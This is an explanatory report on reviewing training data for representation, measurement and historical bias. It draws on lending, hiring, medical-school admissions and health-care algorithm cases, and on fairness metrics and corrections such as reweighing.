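# Reviewing training data for bias before building a model

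## What a review of training data looks for

Data review means checking a dataset's origin, contents and gaps for unfairness before training a model on it. Banks, employers, hospitals and police forces use trained models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from a patrol. These models learn their rules from records of past cases, which may describe an unfair world accurately, measure the wrong thing, or leave people out. Engineers often call all three problems "biased data", but the term is too broad to act on because fixing one problem can leave another in place.

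Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, show this with two imaginary engineers. One notices that her system for detecting smiles in photographs misses women's smiles more often than men's. She collects more pictures of women until she has as many women as men, and the system gets better at women's faces. Her colleague wants to predict which job candidates are suitable, using records of past candidates that were each rated by a human assessor. His model picks out women as suitable much less often than men. He copies her method and collects many more records of women, but the model's results don't change.

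A review of training data looks for groups with too few examples and for biased labels. More data can fix the first problem, but not the second if the new labels come from the same source. For example, a system that detects smiles may have seen too few women, and adding correctly labeled photographs of women gives it the examples it lacks. A system trained on assessors' opinions of candidates treats those opinions as the candidates' actual ability. If the assessors marked women down, more records from the same assessors would repeat that bias.

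### How a model learns, in one loan example

Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, follow a lender through the process. Suppose the lender has records of 1,000 past borrowers. Each record contains features, the recorded inputs the model will use to make predictions (income, occupation and debt history), and a label, the recorded outcome it should learn to predict (whether the person repaid the loan). The lender's team trains on 600 of the records, uses 100 to choose between candidate models, and keeps 300 for a final test. In training, a program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the 600 labels as closely as possible. The finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score between 0 and 1, and the lender grants the loan if the score is above a threshold it has chosen.

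The lender wants to know whether an applicant is creditworthy, but creditworthiness is a construct, meaning that nobody can observe it directly. Repayment of an earlier loan is a proxy for it, meaning a recorded quantity used in place of another. The people on whom the lender will use the finished system are its target population, and they may not resemble the 1,000 people in its files.

"Proxy" is also commonly used for a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic, an attribute such as sex, ethnic origin or age on which the law restricts discrimination. The French penal code lists 26 of these characteristics, according to *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a staff discussion paper from the ACPR, the French supervisor of banks and insurers. Financial firms long handled them by leaving them out of the data, but that no longer achieves much.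 A postcode, a type of telephone or a pattern of spending can correlate strongly with ethnic origin, and a model with enough such features can reconstruct what the firm removed. Some proxies remain legitimate to use. European Commission guidance lets motor insurers charge more for a bigger engine, even though men are more likely to drive cars that have one, because engine size is directly related to risk. Insurers may not price by the driver's height, which correlates with sex but has no such link to accidents.

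Checking whether a model treats groups differently requires counting outcomes in each group. Chhun and colleagues imagine 200 loan applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B, of whom 80 in group A and 50 in group B would repay. The selection rate is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. An error rate is the share of some set of people whom the model gets wrong. In lending, it is useful to separate two kinds of error, refusing good borrowers and approving future defaulters. The table gives selection and error rates for a lending policy that equalises errors and one that equalises selection.

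| | Equal errors: A | Equal errors: B | Equal selection: A | Equal selection: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 74% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Good borrowers refused | 8 of 80 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 20 of 80 (25%) | 0 of 50 (0%) |
| Defaulters approved | 2 of 20 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

When groups repay at different rates, a lender cannot equalise both measures unless it ignores creditworthiness altogether. A real lender also never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment regulation, treats a selection rate below 80% of the rate of the group selected most often as evidence of adverse impact. Under the equal-errors policy, group B's selection rate is 68% of group A's, so the policy would fail this test. Chhun and colleagues find no scientific basis for the 80% threshold, and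 two US financial regulators have since given up the legal doctrine behind it.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a score ranks people. Unlike selection and error rates, it does not depend on where the lender sets its threshold. Group A's 80 good borrowers and 20 defaulters can be matched into 1,600 pairs of one good borrower and one defaulter, and AUC is the share of those pairs in which the good borrower has the higher score. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC is also useful in data review. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, train a separate model to guess a protected characteristic from the other features, and use that model's AUC to measure how strongly those features act as proxies for the characteristic.

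Reviewers need to compute all of these figures separately for each group. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that a credit model can be accurate on average, and profitable, while it refuses creditworthy minority applicants.

### Why more data did not help

Suresh and Guttag express the engineers' story in symbols. *X* stands for the true features of everyone in the target population, and *Y* for their true labels. A sampling function *s* selects the people in the dataset. A function *r* turns their true features into recorded ones, *X′*, and a function *t* turns their true labels into recorded ones, *Y′*. The engineer wants to learn how *X* relates to *Y*, but can observe only how *X′* relates to *Y′* among the people *s* selects.

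The dataset has one row for each sampled person, consisting of *r* applied to that person's features and *t* applied to that person's label. Sampling more people changes *s*, and therefore which rows exist, but it doesn't change *r* or *t*, which produce the new rows in the same way as the old ones.

Suppose half of all women candidates are suitable, but assessors wrongly mark one in five of the suitable ones as unsuitable. The recorded share of suitable women is then 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A sample of 100 women will usually give a figure within about ten points of 40%, and a sample of 10,000 within about one point. In general, if the true share is *p* and assessors wrongly mark a fraction *q* of the suitable women as unsuitable, the recorded share approaches *p*(1 − *q*) as the sample grows. Collecting more data therefore gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number, unless the labels are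 roughly right to begin with.

The limitation runs the other way too. Better labels would not have given the first engineer the photographs of women that she lacked.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) cites work by Gruber and colleagues showing that error-prone labels bias a trained model even when the individual errors follow no pattern. Suresh and Guttag's 2019 claim that purely random measurement noise cancels out given enough data therefore looks too optimistic. For example, if assessors misjudge a random 10% of all candidates, in both directions, a group of whom 80% are suitable appears to be 74% suitable, while a group at 50% stays at 50%. Errors that affect both groups at the same rate thus shrink a real gap of 30 points to 24.

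### The three faults

The symbols leave three places where a dataset can go wrong before training starts:

- The sampling function *s* may pick too few people from some part of the target population, or unsuitable ones. This is representation bias, and it was the smile detector's trouble.
- The recording functions *r* and *t* may err more, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. This is measurement bias, and it was the hiring model's.
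- All three functions may work perfectly, so that the dataset reproduces *X* and *Y* faithfully, along with whatever was unfair in them. This is historical bias.

Suresh and Guttag first placed historical bias with *r* and *t*, as if it were a kind of recording error. In the 2021 version they moved it to *X* and *Y*. Under this version, collecting more data of the same kind still does not help, but an engineer might choose *s* to over-sample or under-sample, deliberately building a dataset that does not mirror the world. For measurement bias, they suggest finding a better way to measure.

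These faults can be hard to tell apart. If half the women were suitable and assessors marked down a fifth of those, the hiring engineer would see 40% of the women recorded as suitable. He would see the same figure if 40% were suitable and the assessors rated everyone accurately, so he can't tell from the ratings alone which happened. A reviewer has to find out who the assessors were, what they were asked to judge and whether anyone checked their ratings against later performance, which is why data review covers a dataset's origin as well as its contents.

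Other faults arise after the dataset is built. Aggregation bias occurs when one model serves groups for whom the same features mean different things. Evaluation bias occurs when the test data do not resemble the target population. Deployment bias occurs when people use a system for something its builders did not intend. Learning bias comes from the training method.

### Disparity, bias and discrimination

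In this report, "bias" has so far meant a fault in data. Elsewhere it often means a property of a model's results. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers use "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination" interchangeably. Chhun and colleagues offer a clearer scheme with three levels, each requiring more than the last.

A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in what a model does. For example, a lending model that uses income will, by design, give two groups different scores if their incomes differ. This difference is a statistical observation, and there may be nothing wrong with it.

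A disparity is a bias when it reflects a systematic departure from some standard, and anyone who alleges bias has to name that standard. The standard is often accuracy. If the lending model also made more mistakes about one group than about the other, it would be biased by that standard, regardless of the groups' incomes.

Discrimination is a bias that someone with the authority to judge considers unacceptable, given the use, the harm, the rights affected and the law. A supervisor applies a legal standard, and a bank may adopt a stricter one. European law also recognises indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral practice puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is unlawful unless it has an objective and proportionate justification.

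Anyone with the records can measure a disparity, but the data alone can't establish whether it is discrimination. Calling the disparity a bias requires an argument about what standard the data should meet. This argument is difficult for historical bias because the records are accurate, so the standard must be something other than accuracy.

### The case for reviewing data first

Reviewing the data first is an alternative to relying on the many techniques that correct a model during or after training, such as imposing a fairness constraint or adjusting the thresholds. The case for it rests on two testable claims. The first is that a test against faulty labels has the same fault as the labels, and the second is that a correction works only if it suits the fault present.

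*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a bank where recorded repayment is a skewed measure of true creditworthiness for one gender. The bank trains its model on recorded repayment and applies its corrections to that label too. The model's predicted probabilities look right when compared with the records, but they are wrong for the affected group when compared with true creditworthiness, which only a simulation can supply. The error grows as the skew increases.

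*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports the same effect in systems that trace outlines in pictures, and calls it the "biased ruler effect". The experimenters deliberately corrupted labels and kept a clean set for comparison. When they raised the corruption from 50% to 75% on a set of face photographs, the gap between groups narrowed from 11.4% to 10.0% as measured against the corrupted labels, but widened from 5.5% to 17.0% as measured against the clean ones. A developer trying to close the gap measured with corrupted labels could therefore have made the actual gap worse. Error rates in lending are open to the same objection, as Chhun and colleagues acknowledge, because they are calculated as if the recorded outcomes were correct.

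How well a correction for bias works depends on what is wrong with the data. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) tested this most directly in *No evaluation without fair representation*. They took real datasets with little discrimination in them, treated them as fair, and introduced one kind of bias at a time. To create faulty labels, for instance, they subtracted a penalty from one group's scores before applying the pass mark. They then trained models on the altered data, applied various corrections, and tested the results on unaltered data. The corrections' effectiveness varied with the kind of bias, and the familiar trade-off between fairness and accuracy disappeared when the test data were unaltered. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) shows, through analysis and numerical experiments, that a mismatched correction can also do harm, because a fairness constraint applied naively to faulty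 data can make the outcome less fair than before.

*Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, in a simplified theoretical setting, a single constraint can undo both under-representation and wrongly negative labels. The constraint, called equal opportunity, requires the model to approve the same share of good candidates in each group. Developers still need to diagnose the bias in their data, because not every constraint works this way. Requiring equal selection rates fails on the same data, and the paper recommends matching the intervention to the diagnosed problem instead of looking for a universal one.

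Diagnosis is the weaker step because, as Legast and colleagues observe, little research deals with finding the fault in a given dataset. They knew which fault they were dealing with because they had introduced it themselves. Reviewers may also be concentrating on the wrong faults. When Ceccon and colleagues introduced faults into seven datasets in a similar way, leaving members of a disadvantaged group out of the training data did less harm than researchers usually assume. Faulty labels, combined with features that act as proxies for the protected characteristic, could do far more harm.

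## Historical bias in accurate records

Historical bias remains even when records are accurate and complete, because it comes from the world they describe. Suppose, as Suresh and Guttag do, that the police could log every crime exactly (they can't, and arrest records have other problems). The log might still show more crime in poor neighbourhoods, for reasons that go far back in their history. A police force that trained a model on the log would subject residents of those neighbourhoods to more patrols.

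### Decisions and outcomes

Some labels record what an official decided about a person, such as "hired", "admitted" or "refused", while others record what later happened to the person, such as a loan default. Historical bias can affect both, but a reviewer has to ask different questions about each.

When the label is a decision, the bias comes from the people who made it. The reviewer asks whether they would have made the same decision about the same application with a different name on it. She can also look for a better label. A medical school could replace "admitted" with its students' later exam results, although it would have no results for the applicants it rejected.

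When the label is an outcome, unequal circumstances may have produced it even if no one was prejudiced at the time. Suppose one borrower in five has an emergency each year, such as a car breaking down. Of the borrowers who have one, half of those without savings default, but only a tenth of those with savings do. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B have no savings, 3.6% of group A and 6.8% of group B will default. If group B has less because banks long refused its members mortgages, the default figures reflect those refusals even though every label is correct.

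The label records whether these borrowers defaulted, not someone's judgment of them, so the reviewer has nobody to interview about it and no more accurate label to look for. She asks what produced the gap, whether the lender contributed to it, and whether refusing more loans to group B will leave its members with even less to fall back on. A model given everyone's savings would treat two people with equal savings alike, regardless of group. But if the lender refused everyone without savings, it would approve 80% of group A and 40% of group B.

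A label that records a decision can also be a case of measurement bias, depending on what the model is meant to predict. A London medical school set out to predict its selectors' decisions, and its admission records were accurate for that purpose. The same records would be a doubtful measure of who would make a good doctor. The engineer with the hiring model wanted to predict suitability, so his assessors' ratings were a faulty measurement.

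### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school had about 2,500 applicants a year, rejected three-quarters of them on the written application alone, and made offers to some 70% of those it interviewed. Franglen studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants and wrote rules to imitate them. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. The rules came from past decisions, although no model was trained in the modern sense.

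In 1979 the program and the human assessors graded the same applicants, and their grades agreed in 90 to 95% of cases. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and women lost three points on average. When some staff examined the program and noticed these rules, Franglen assured them that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would have only a marginal effect.

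Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission, a public body with powers to investigate discrimination, found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) write in *A Blot on the Profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial, that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or origin. They stress that the program was "not introducing new bias" but reflecting what the selectors already did.

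The school's test could not have caught this because it measured how closely the program matched the selectors' decisions, so a program that copied their prejudices exactly would have earned full marks. The test was also too coarse to detect an effect of this size. Sixty applicants in 2,000 is 3%, less than the 5 to 10% of cases in which the program and the panel already disagreed, so a version without the penalties might have passed just as easily.

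Comparing St George's with other schools would have misled a reviewer too. About 12% of its students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so it looked better than many of its peers. Lowry and Macpherson point out that the share among students means little without the share among applicants, which nobody could obtain because the application form had no question on racial origin. The commission therefore recommended adding one. The commission could prove its case at St George's only because Franglen had put the penalties in code, where investigators could read them.

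### Amazon's recruiting tool

Much less is known about the recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned. The main account is a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which draws on five anonymous people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, and taught them to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The tool rated applicants from one to five stars. The team trained it on ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

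By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool did not rate candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon made the models neutral to the terms it had found, but could not be sure that they would not sort candidates unfairly in other ways. It disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because of the bias and because the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random.

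Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Axios' *Amazon's AI recruiter favored men* (2018) presents this as a denial that recruiters used its recommendations. Dastin more carefully notes that Amazon did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

Both accounts trace the bias to the male majority among the résumés, but that majority is not enough to explain it. If 800 men and 200 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, the word "women's" would not help predict who got hired, and nothing in the data would lead a model predicting hires to penalise it. Perhaps Amazon had hired women at a lower rate, and the tool copied past decisions as the St George's program did. Or perhaps the models scored résumés by their resemblance to earlier ones, which counted against women because most earlier résumés came from men. Neither account reports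 which label the models were trained to predict, so the tool is a weaker example of historical bias than its fame suggests.

### "The data are accurate, so the model is fair"

People who defend a model often point to the accuracy of its data. Spelled out, their argument needs four premises:

1. The records state correctly what happened to each person.
2. The people in the records resemble those on whom the organisation will use the model.
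3. The model reproduces the patterns in the records without exaggerating them.
4. Decisions that follow those patterns are fair.

The first three are factual, so a reviewer can check them. The third fails more easily than one might expect. Chhun and colleagues explain that training a model to minimise its average error favours the majority group, and that a complex model can combine modest differences into large ones. They suggest comparing the gap between groups in the model's outputs with the gap in a reference, such as actual default rates. If the gap in the outputs is larger, the model has amplified the disparity. If the two are about equal, the model has passed on an existing disparity, and the developer should look for remedies in the data.

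The fourth premise is a moral claim, and the accuracy of the data is not evidence for it. At St George's, the records of past decisions were correct and the program reproduced those decisions closely, but the result was discrimination. A lender has a better defence than the school had, because its data record whether borrowers repaid rather than a selector's opinion of them.

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, show what else such a defence has to assume. They separate the space of constructs from the observed space of recorded features and the decision space of outputs. Nobody can prove that the whole process is fair without assuming something about how constructs turn into observations. The paper examines two such assumptions:

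- "What you see is what you get": the observations reflect the constructs closely, so a recorded difference between groups is real.
- "We're all equal": the groups do not differ in the construct, so social structure must have produced the recorded difference.

If the records accurately reflect the constructs they are meant to measure, it is fair to treat people with similar records similarly, and forcing equal selection rates would treat similar people differently. If the groups are equal in those constructs, the differences between their records are a distortion, which equal selection rates correct and which treating similar records similarly builds into the decisions. Because the constructs are unobservable, we cannot tell from the dataset which assumption is right.

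In the savings example, though, both assumptions can be true at once. The recorded difference is real if the construct is whether an applicant will repay this loan, but the groups may well be equal if it is whether the applicant would repay after an equal start in life. People who disagree about historical bias in lending can therefore accept the same facts and differ over which construct a lender should act on. The dispute at St George's was more factual. Lowry and Macpherson reject one possible defence of the penalties, that applicants with foreign names spoke poor English, by arguing that everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of the language.

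### The cost of altering accurate data

A lender can object that it needs the true probability of default, and that adjusting accurate records until the groups look alike will make it misjudge its losses and lend to people who can't repay. Chhun and colleagues treat this as a structural conflict in finance, where firms must distinguish between customers by risk to stay in business, and some protected characteristics correlate with risk. European consumer-credit rules also give the objection some moral weight, because they require banks to assess creditworthiness mainly to protect borrowers from loans that should not be granted. The European Union's AI Act puts more emphasis on the opposite danger, that lenders will turn away people who would have repaid.

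In the savings example, suppose 100 people apply from each group and the lender approves 60 from each, instead of 80 from group A and 40 from group B. It now lends to 20 people in group B who have no savings and would have been refused under the old rule. On average, 18 of them repay and two default. The lender also refuses 20 people in group A who have savings, nearly all of whom would have repaid.

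One reply is that a lender can keep an accurate estimate of risk without basing every approval on it alone. It can use one model to decide how much money to set aside for losses and a different rule to decide who gets a loan. This addresses the worry about misjudged losses but doesn't help the two people in default. They might be better off with a smaller first loan, but the lender would have to change its product to offer one, which adjusting the training data can't do.

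The law also forbids some uses of accurate statistics. In its 2011 Test-Achats ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union barred insurers from setting prices by sex, even where the statistics support it. Women have fewer car accidents than men, so pricing by sex had favoured women, and the ban shifted costs between policyholders. Chhun and colleagues also recall that American insurers in the late 19th century considered the link between skin colour and life expectancy scientifically established, and priced policies accordingly. The insurers' figures may well have been accurate, but few people today would accept the practice.

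### Pictures of chief executives

Suresh and Guttag give a harder example than lending, one in which nobody is refused anything. In 2018, women led 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. They ask whether an image search for "CEO" should also return 5% women, which would mean one woman on a page of 20 pictures.

Researchers call the possible harm representational, meaning that it reinforces a stereotype about a group, as opposed to allocative, meaning that it withholds a resource or an opportunity. A girl who wonders what a chief executive looks like may learn from the search results that the job is for men. A journalist who wants to illustrate how few women run large companies would be misled by results that were half women. Both type "CEO", so the search engine cannot distinguish them by their query.

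The 5% figure also depends on which companies one counts. Most chief executives run firms far smaller than those in the Fortune 500, so someone has to choose which companies to include before anyone can judge whether the results are accurate. Suresh and Guttag conclude that various stakeholders, including the people affected, should weigh the harms and decide, even if their decision departs from data that perfectly reflect the world. Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. The example doesn't settle how high that proportion should be, and neither equal numbers nor the current share is obviously right.

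### How reviewers look for it

Suresh and Guttag write that recognising historical bias requires looking back at how an application and its data developed over time. Reviewers usually start by asking the people who made the past decisions what the written policy was, what people did when it gave no answer, and which applicants they considered risky or unsuitable. The answers can reveal rules that the dataset doesn't record, but people often don't know their own habits, or they play them down, so reviewers need to check interviews against documents and results. At St George's, a reviewer who had relied on Franglen's assurance would have concluded that the rules hardly mattered.

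A reviewer can look for a policy's effect on a gap between groups by comparing records from before and after the policy changed. Suppose a lender dropped its minimum-deposit rule in 2019, and the gap in approvals between two groups halved the next year. The rule then probably accounted for part of the gap. This inference assumes that the applicants stayed the same, but a new rule often changes who applies. Policy changes also matter for training, because "approved" has a different meaning after the change, and a model trained on both periods will mix the two meanings.

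Reviewers can also compare similar cases from different groups. Chris McManus and Peter Richards did this for about 1,300 people who applied to British medical schools in 1981. British applicants with non-European surnames were less likely to be accepted, and neither their academic achievement nor late applications explained the difference. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, later followed 6,901 people who had applied in 1990 to the country's 28 medical schools, to find out whether and at what stage minority applicants were at a disadvantage. Research published in 1995 found less bias than before, though several schools had not eliminated it. (A measure called conditional demographic disparity condenses comparisons of this kind into one number.)

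The result of such a comparison depends on what the reviewer holds equal. In the savings example, borrowers with equal savings default at the same rate in both groups, so a comparison that holds savings equal shows no gap. Yet the unequal savings are the historical bias. If the reviewer leaves savings out, she may blame the lender for a difference it did not cause.

Paired-application experiments provide evidence from outside the dataset. An experimenter sends employers two applications that are identical except for the name, which suggests a different sex or ethnic origin. If one set of names receives 30 invitations from 100 employers and the other receives 20, and the difference is too large to be chance, the employers must have reacted to the names. The experimenter doesn't have to choose which factors to hold equal, because both applications were written to match. But the method tests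 today's employers rather than those who produced the records, and it usually covers only the first stage of selection. It is of little use for outcomes such as default, which depend on things an experimenter can't change, such as how much a family was able to save over forty years.

These methods help establish who or what produced a difference between groups, but they cannot settle whether a decision-maker may act on a real difference.

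### Reweighing and its results

If an organisation decides that its model should not reproduce a gap in the records, it can correct the data before training. One common method is reweighing, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders developed. It changes how much each record counts without changing any features or labels.

The 200 loan applicants from the previous section show how it works. In group A, 80 of 100 repay, and in group B, 50 of 100 do, so the overall repayment rate is 65%. If repayment had nothing to do with group, 65 people in each group would repay and 35 would default. For each combination of group and label, the developer divides this expected number by the actual number to get a weight.

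| Records | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 80 | 65 | 0.81 |
| Group A, defaulted | 20 | 35 | 1.75 |
| Group B, repaid | 50 | 65 | 1.30 |
| Group B, defaulted | 50 | 35 | 0.70 |

During training, the program multiplies each record's error by the record's weight. A mistake about a group A defaulter therefore counts two and a half times as much as a mistake about a group B defaulter. In the weighted data both groups repay at 65%, so group membership no longer predicts repayment. The model may still select the groups at different rates, because the groups can differ in other features.

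The lender's objection is that if it took the weighted data in the table at face value, it would expect 35 defaults in group B and get 50. If the label records a past decision instead, the same weights may bring the data closer to the truth, provided the groups really were equally suitable.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) tests reweighing and other corrections on 20,000 applications to a Southern European digital lender, where 15.2% of borrowers defaulted within twelve months. Its main fairness measure is the disparate-impact ratio, the selection rate of a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic subgroup divided by that of the comparison group. A logistic regression model had an AUC of 0.734 and a ratio of 0.67, even though it used no sensitive attributes. Among applicants who would repay, it approved members of the subgroup 16.5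 percentage points less often. A neural network ranked applicants better, with an AUC of 0.792, but its ratio was only 0.58.

Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85, above the four-fifths threshold, and lowered AUC by 0.011. Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model alongside a second model that predicts people's group from the first model's predictions, reached a ratio of 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, making it both fairer and more accurate than the uncorrected logistic regression. Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume.

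These results show that a developer can narrow a gap in selection with little loss of AUC, but not that historical bias caused the gap, since faulty features could have produced the same ratio. The loss of AUC is also hard to interpret, because Alcarva measured it against the lender's records, which may reflect past exclusion.

Simulations avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how large the historical bias is. In the savings example, she could set the share without savings to 20% in both groups. Group B's default rate would fall from 6.8% to 3.6%, so she would know that unequal savings account for the whole gap of 3.2 points. She could then apply a correction in the unequal world and compare the resulting decisions with those a lender would make in the equal one. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* uses artificial data in this way to study different types of bias separately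 and to trace how each relates to fairness measures and model performance.

Nobody knows what real borrowers' default rates would have been in an equal world, so a developer who corrects real data has to choose the size of the correction without that benchmark. A badly chosen correction can harm the people it is meant to help. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* identifies cases in which constraints meant to make decision rules fairer leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

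## Labels that measure the wrong thing

If a hospital uses treatment cost as its label for illness, a model trained on that label can wrongly predict who is ill, because equally ill patients don't all receive equally expensive care. This can happen even if the hospital recorded every payment correctly. Researchers often call this problem label bias, which is measurement bias in the column that the model learns to predict.

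### From a construct to a label

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) use an account of measurement from the social sciences, in which assumptions link a construct, such as a patient's need for care, to its proxy, such as the cost of treatment. One assumption is that patients who need more care cost more to treat. Another is that billing mistakes are small and equally common across groups. Developers often leave both assumptions unstated and soon talk about cost as if it were need.

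Even measuring height requires assumptions of this kind. Repeated readings with a ruler differ slightly, but their average approaches the person's true height as long as the readings don't tend to be too high or too low. On dating websites, men and women both exaggerate their height, and men do it more often and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would therefore overstate both sexes' heights and the gap between them.

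A label can also measure something other than what it is assumed to measure. In *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, Coston (2026) describes a British welfare department that wanted to detect fraudulent claims. Fraud requires intent, which is hard to establish, so the department used any inaccuracy in a claim as its label, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Independent investigators later found that the system's errors were unevenly distributed by age and disability.

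### Questions to ask of a label

Social scientists ask whether a measurement is reliable (repeating it would give the same result) and valid (it measures the right thing). Jacobs and Wallach recommend one test of reliability and distinguish seven kinds of validity. The table turns each into a question for a hospital that uses cost as its label for health need.

| Test | What it concerns | Question about cost as a label for need |
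|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Stability while the construct stays the same | Does a patient whose health hasn't changed cost about the same next year? |
| Face validity | Plausibility | Do patients whom doctors know to be very ill usually cost more? |
| Content validity | Covering all of the construct and nothing else | Does cost also depend on access to care? |
| Convergent validity | Agreement with established measures | Do costs rise with the number of chronic conditions? |
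| Discriminant validity | Not picking up some other construct | Is cost tied to race or income more closely than illness would explain? |
| Predictive validity | Relation to facts left out of the measure | Do patients with equal costs have similar blood pressure? |
| Hypothesis validity | Support for well-founded findings | Do poorer people, who tend to have worse health, come out as needier? |
| Consequential validity | Effects of using the measure | Who goes without extra care if the hospital selects by cost? |

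Unreliable labels are often the easiest to spot. Jacobs and Wallach mention a model that rated teachers by their pupils' test results. It gave Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, and his teaching can hardly have changed that much. But a reliable label can still be invalid. If police patrol one neighbourhood heavily every year, its arrest figures will be high every year, whatever its residents do.

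Agreement between measures can also mislead a reviewer. Two tools for predicting crime may give similar scores simply because both use arrests as their label, so comparing two measures helps only if they don't share the same fault. Jacobs and Wallach describe validity as "always a matter of degree", so a reviewer can gather evidence for or against a label but can't prove that it is valid.

Coston turned discriminant validity into a statistical test that a reviewer could run on a trial model. The reviewer names an outcome the model should not be predicting and checks whether the scores predict it less well than the intended outcome. Coston tried this on a law-school admissions model trained to predict first-year grades from an entrance test and undergraduate marks. Its scores predicted whether students had above-median grades with an AUC of only 0.63, but predicted whether they were white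 with an AUC of 0.89, so the model failed the test for race. It passed the same test for gender.

The AUC figures are better evidence here than the test, which compares average prediction errors. In these data, 93% of the students were white, and about half had above-median grades. With a useless score, one could predict only that every student has a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. The average error (log loss) would be 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so this score would also fail the test, even though it contains no information about anyone's race. Coston adjusts the predictions to each outcome's frequency before comparing them, but this doesn't remove the advantage of a lopsided outcome.

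### Medical cost as a label for health need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, and commercial software helps choose which patients get them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital, using the risk scores, insurance claims and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

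The programme was meant for the patients who would benefit most. Health systems assumed these were the patients with the greatest need, and the manufacturer used total medical cost in the coming year as its label for need. The model did not use race as a feature.

Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs in the following year ($5,147 and $4,995 at the median score), so the model was fair when judged by its own label. But Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Because this count depends on doctors having diagnosed the conditions, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood-pressure readings. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

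Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but poorer patients may still get less care because they lack transport or can't leave work or children. Other research documents distrust among Black patients and prejudice among doctors. Black patients also had lower spending on surgery and specialists, and higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore understate how ill Black patients were.

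A check of selection rates would not have revealed any of this, because Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. If anything, the four-fifths rule would have identified White patients as the disadvantaged group.

The researchers estimated the size of the shortfall by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally sick. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase comes from the simulation and not from a retrained model, although people often quote it as the result of repairing the model.

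A separate experiment shows more clearly what a different label can do. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs in this group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
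| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients. A developer looking at overall performance might have thought the choice unimportant, because all three models were reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and ill ones.

The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

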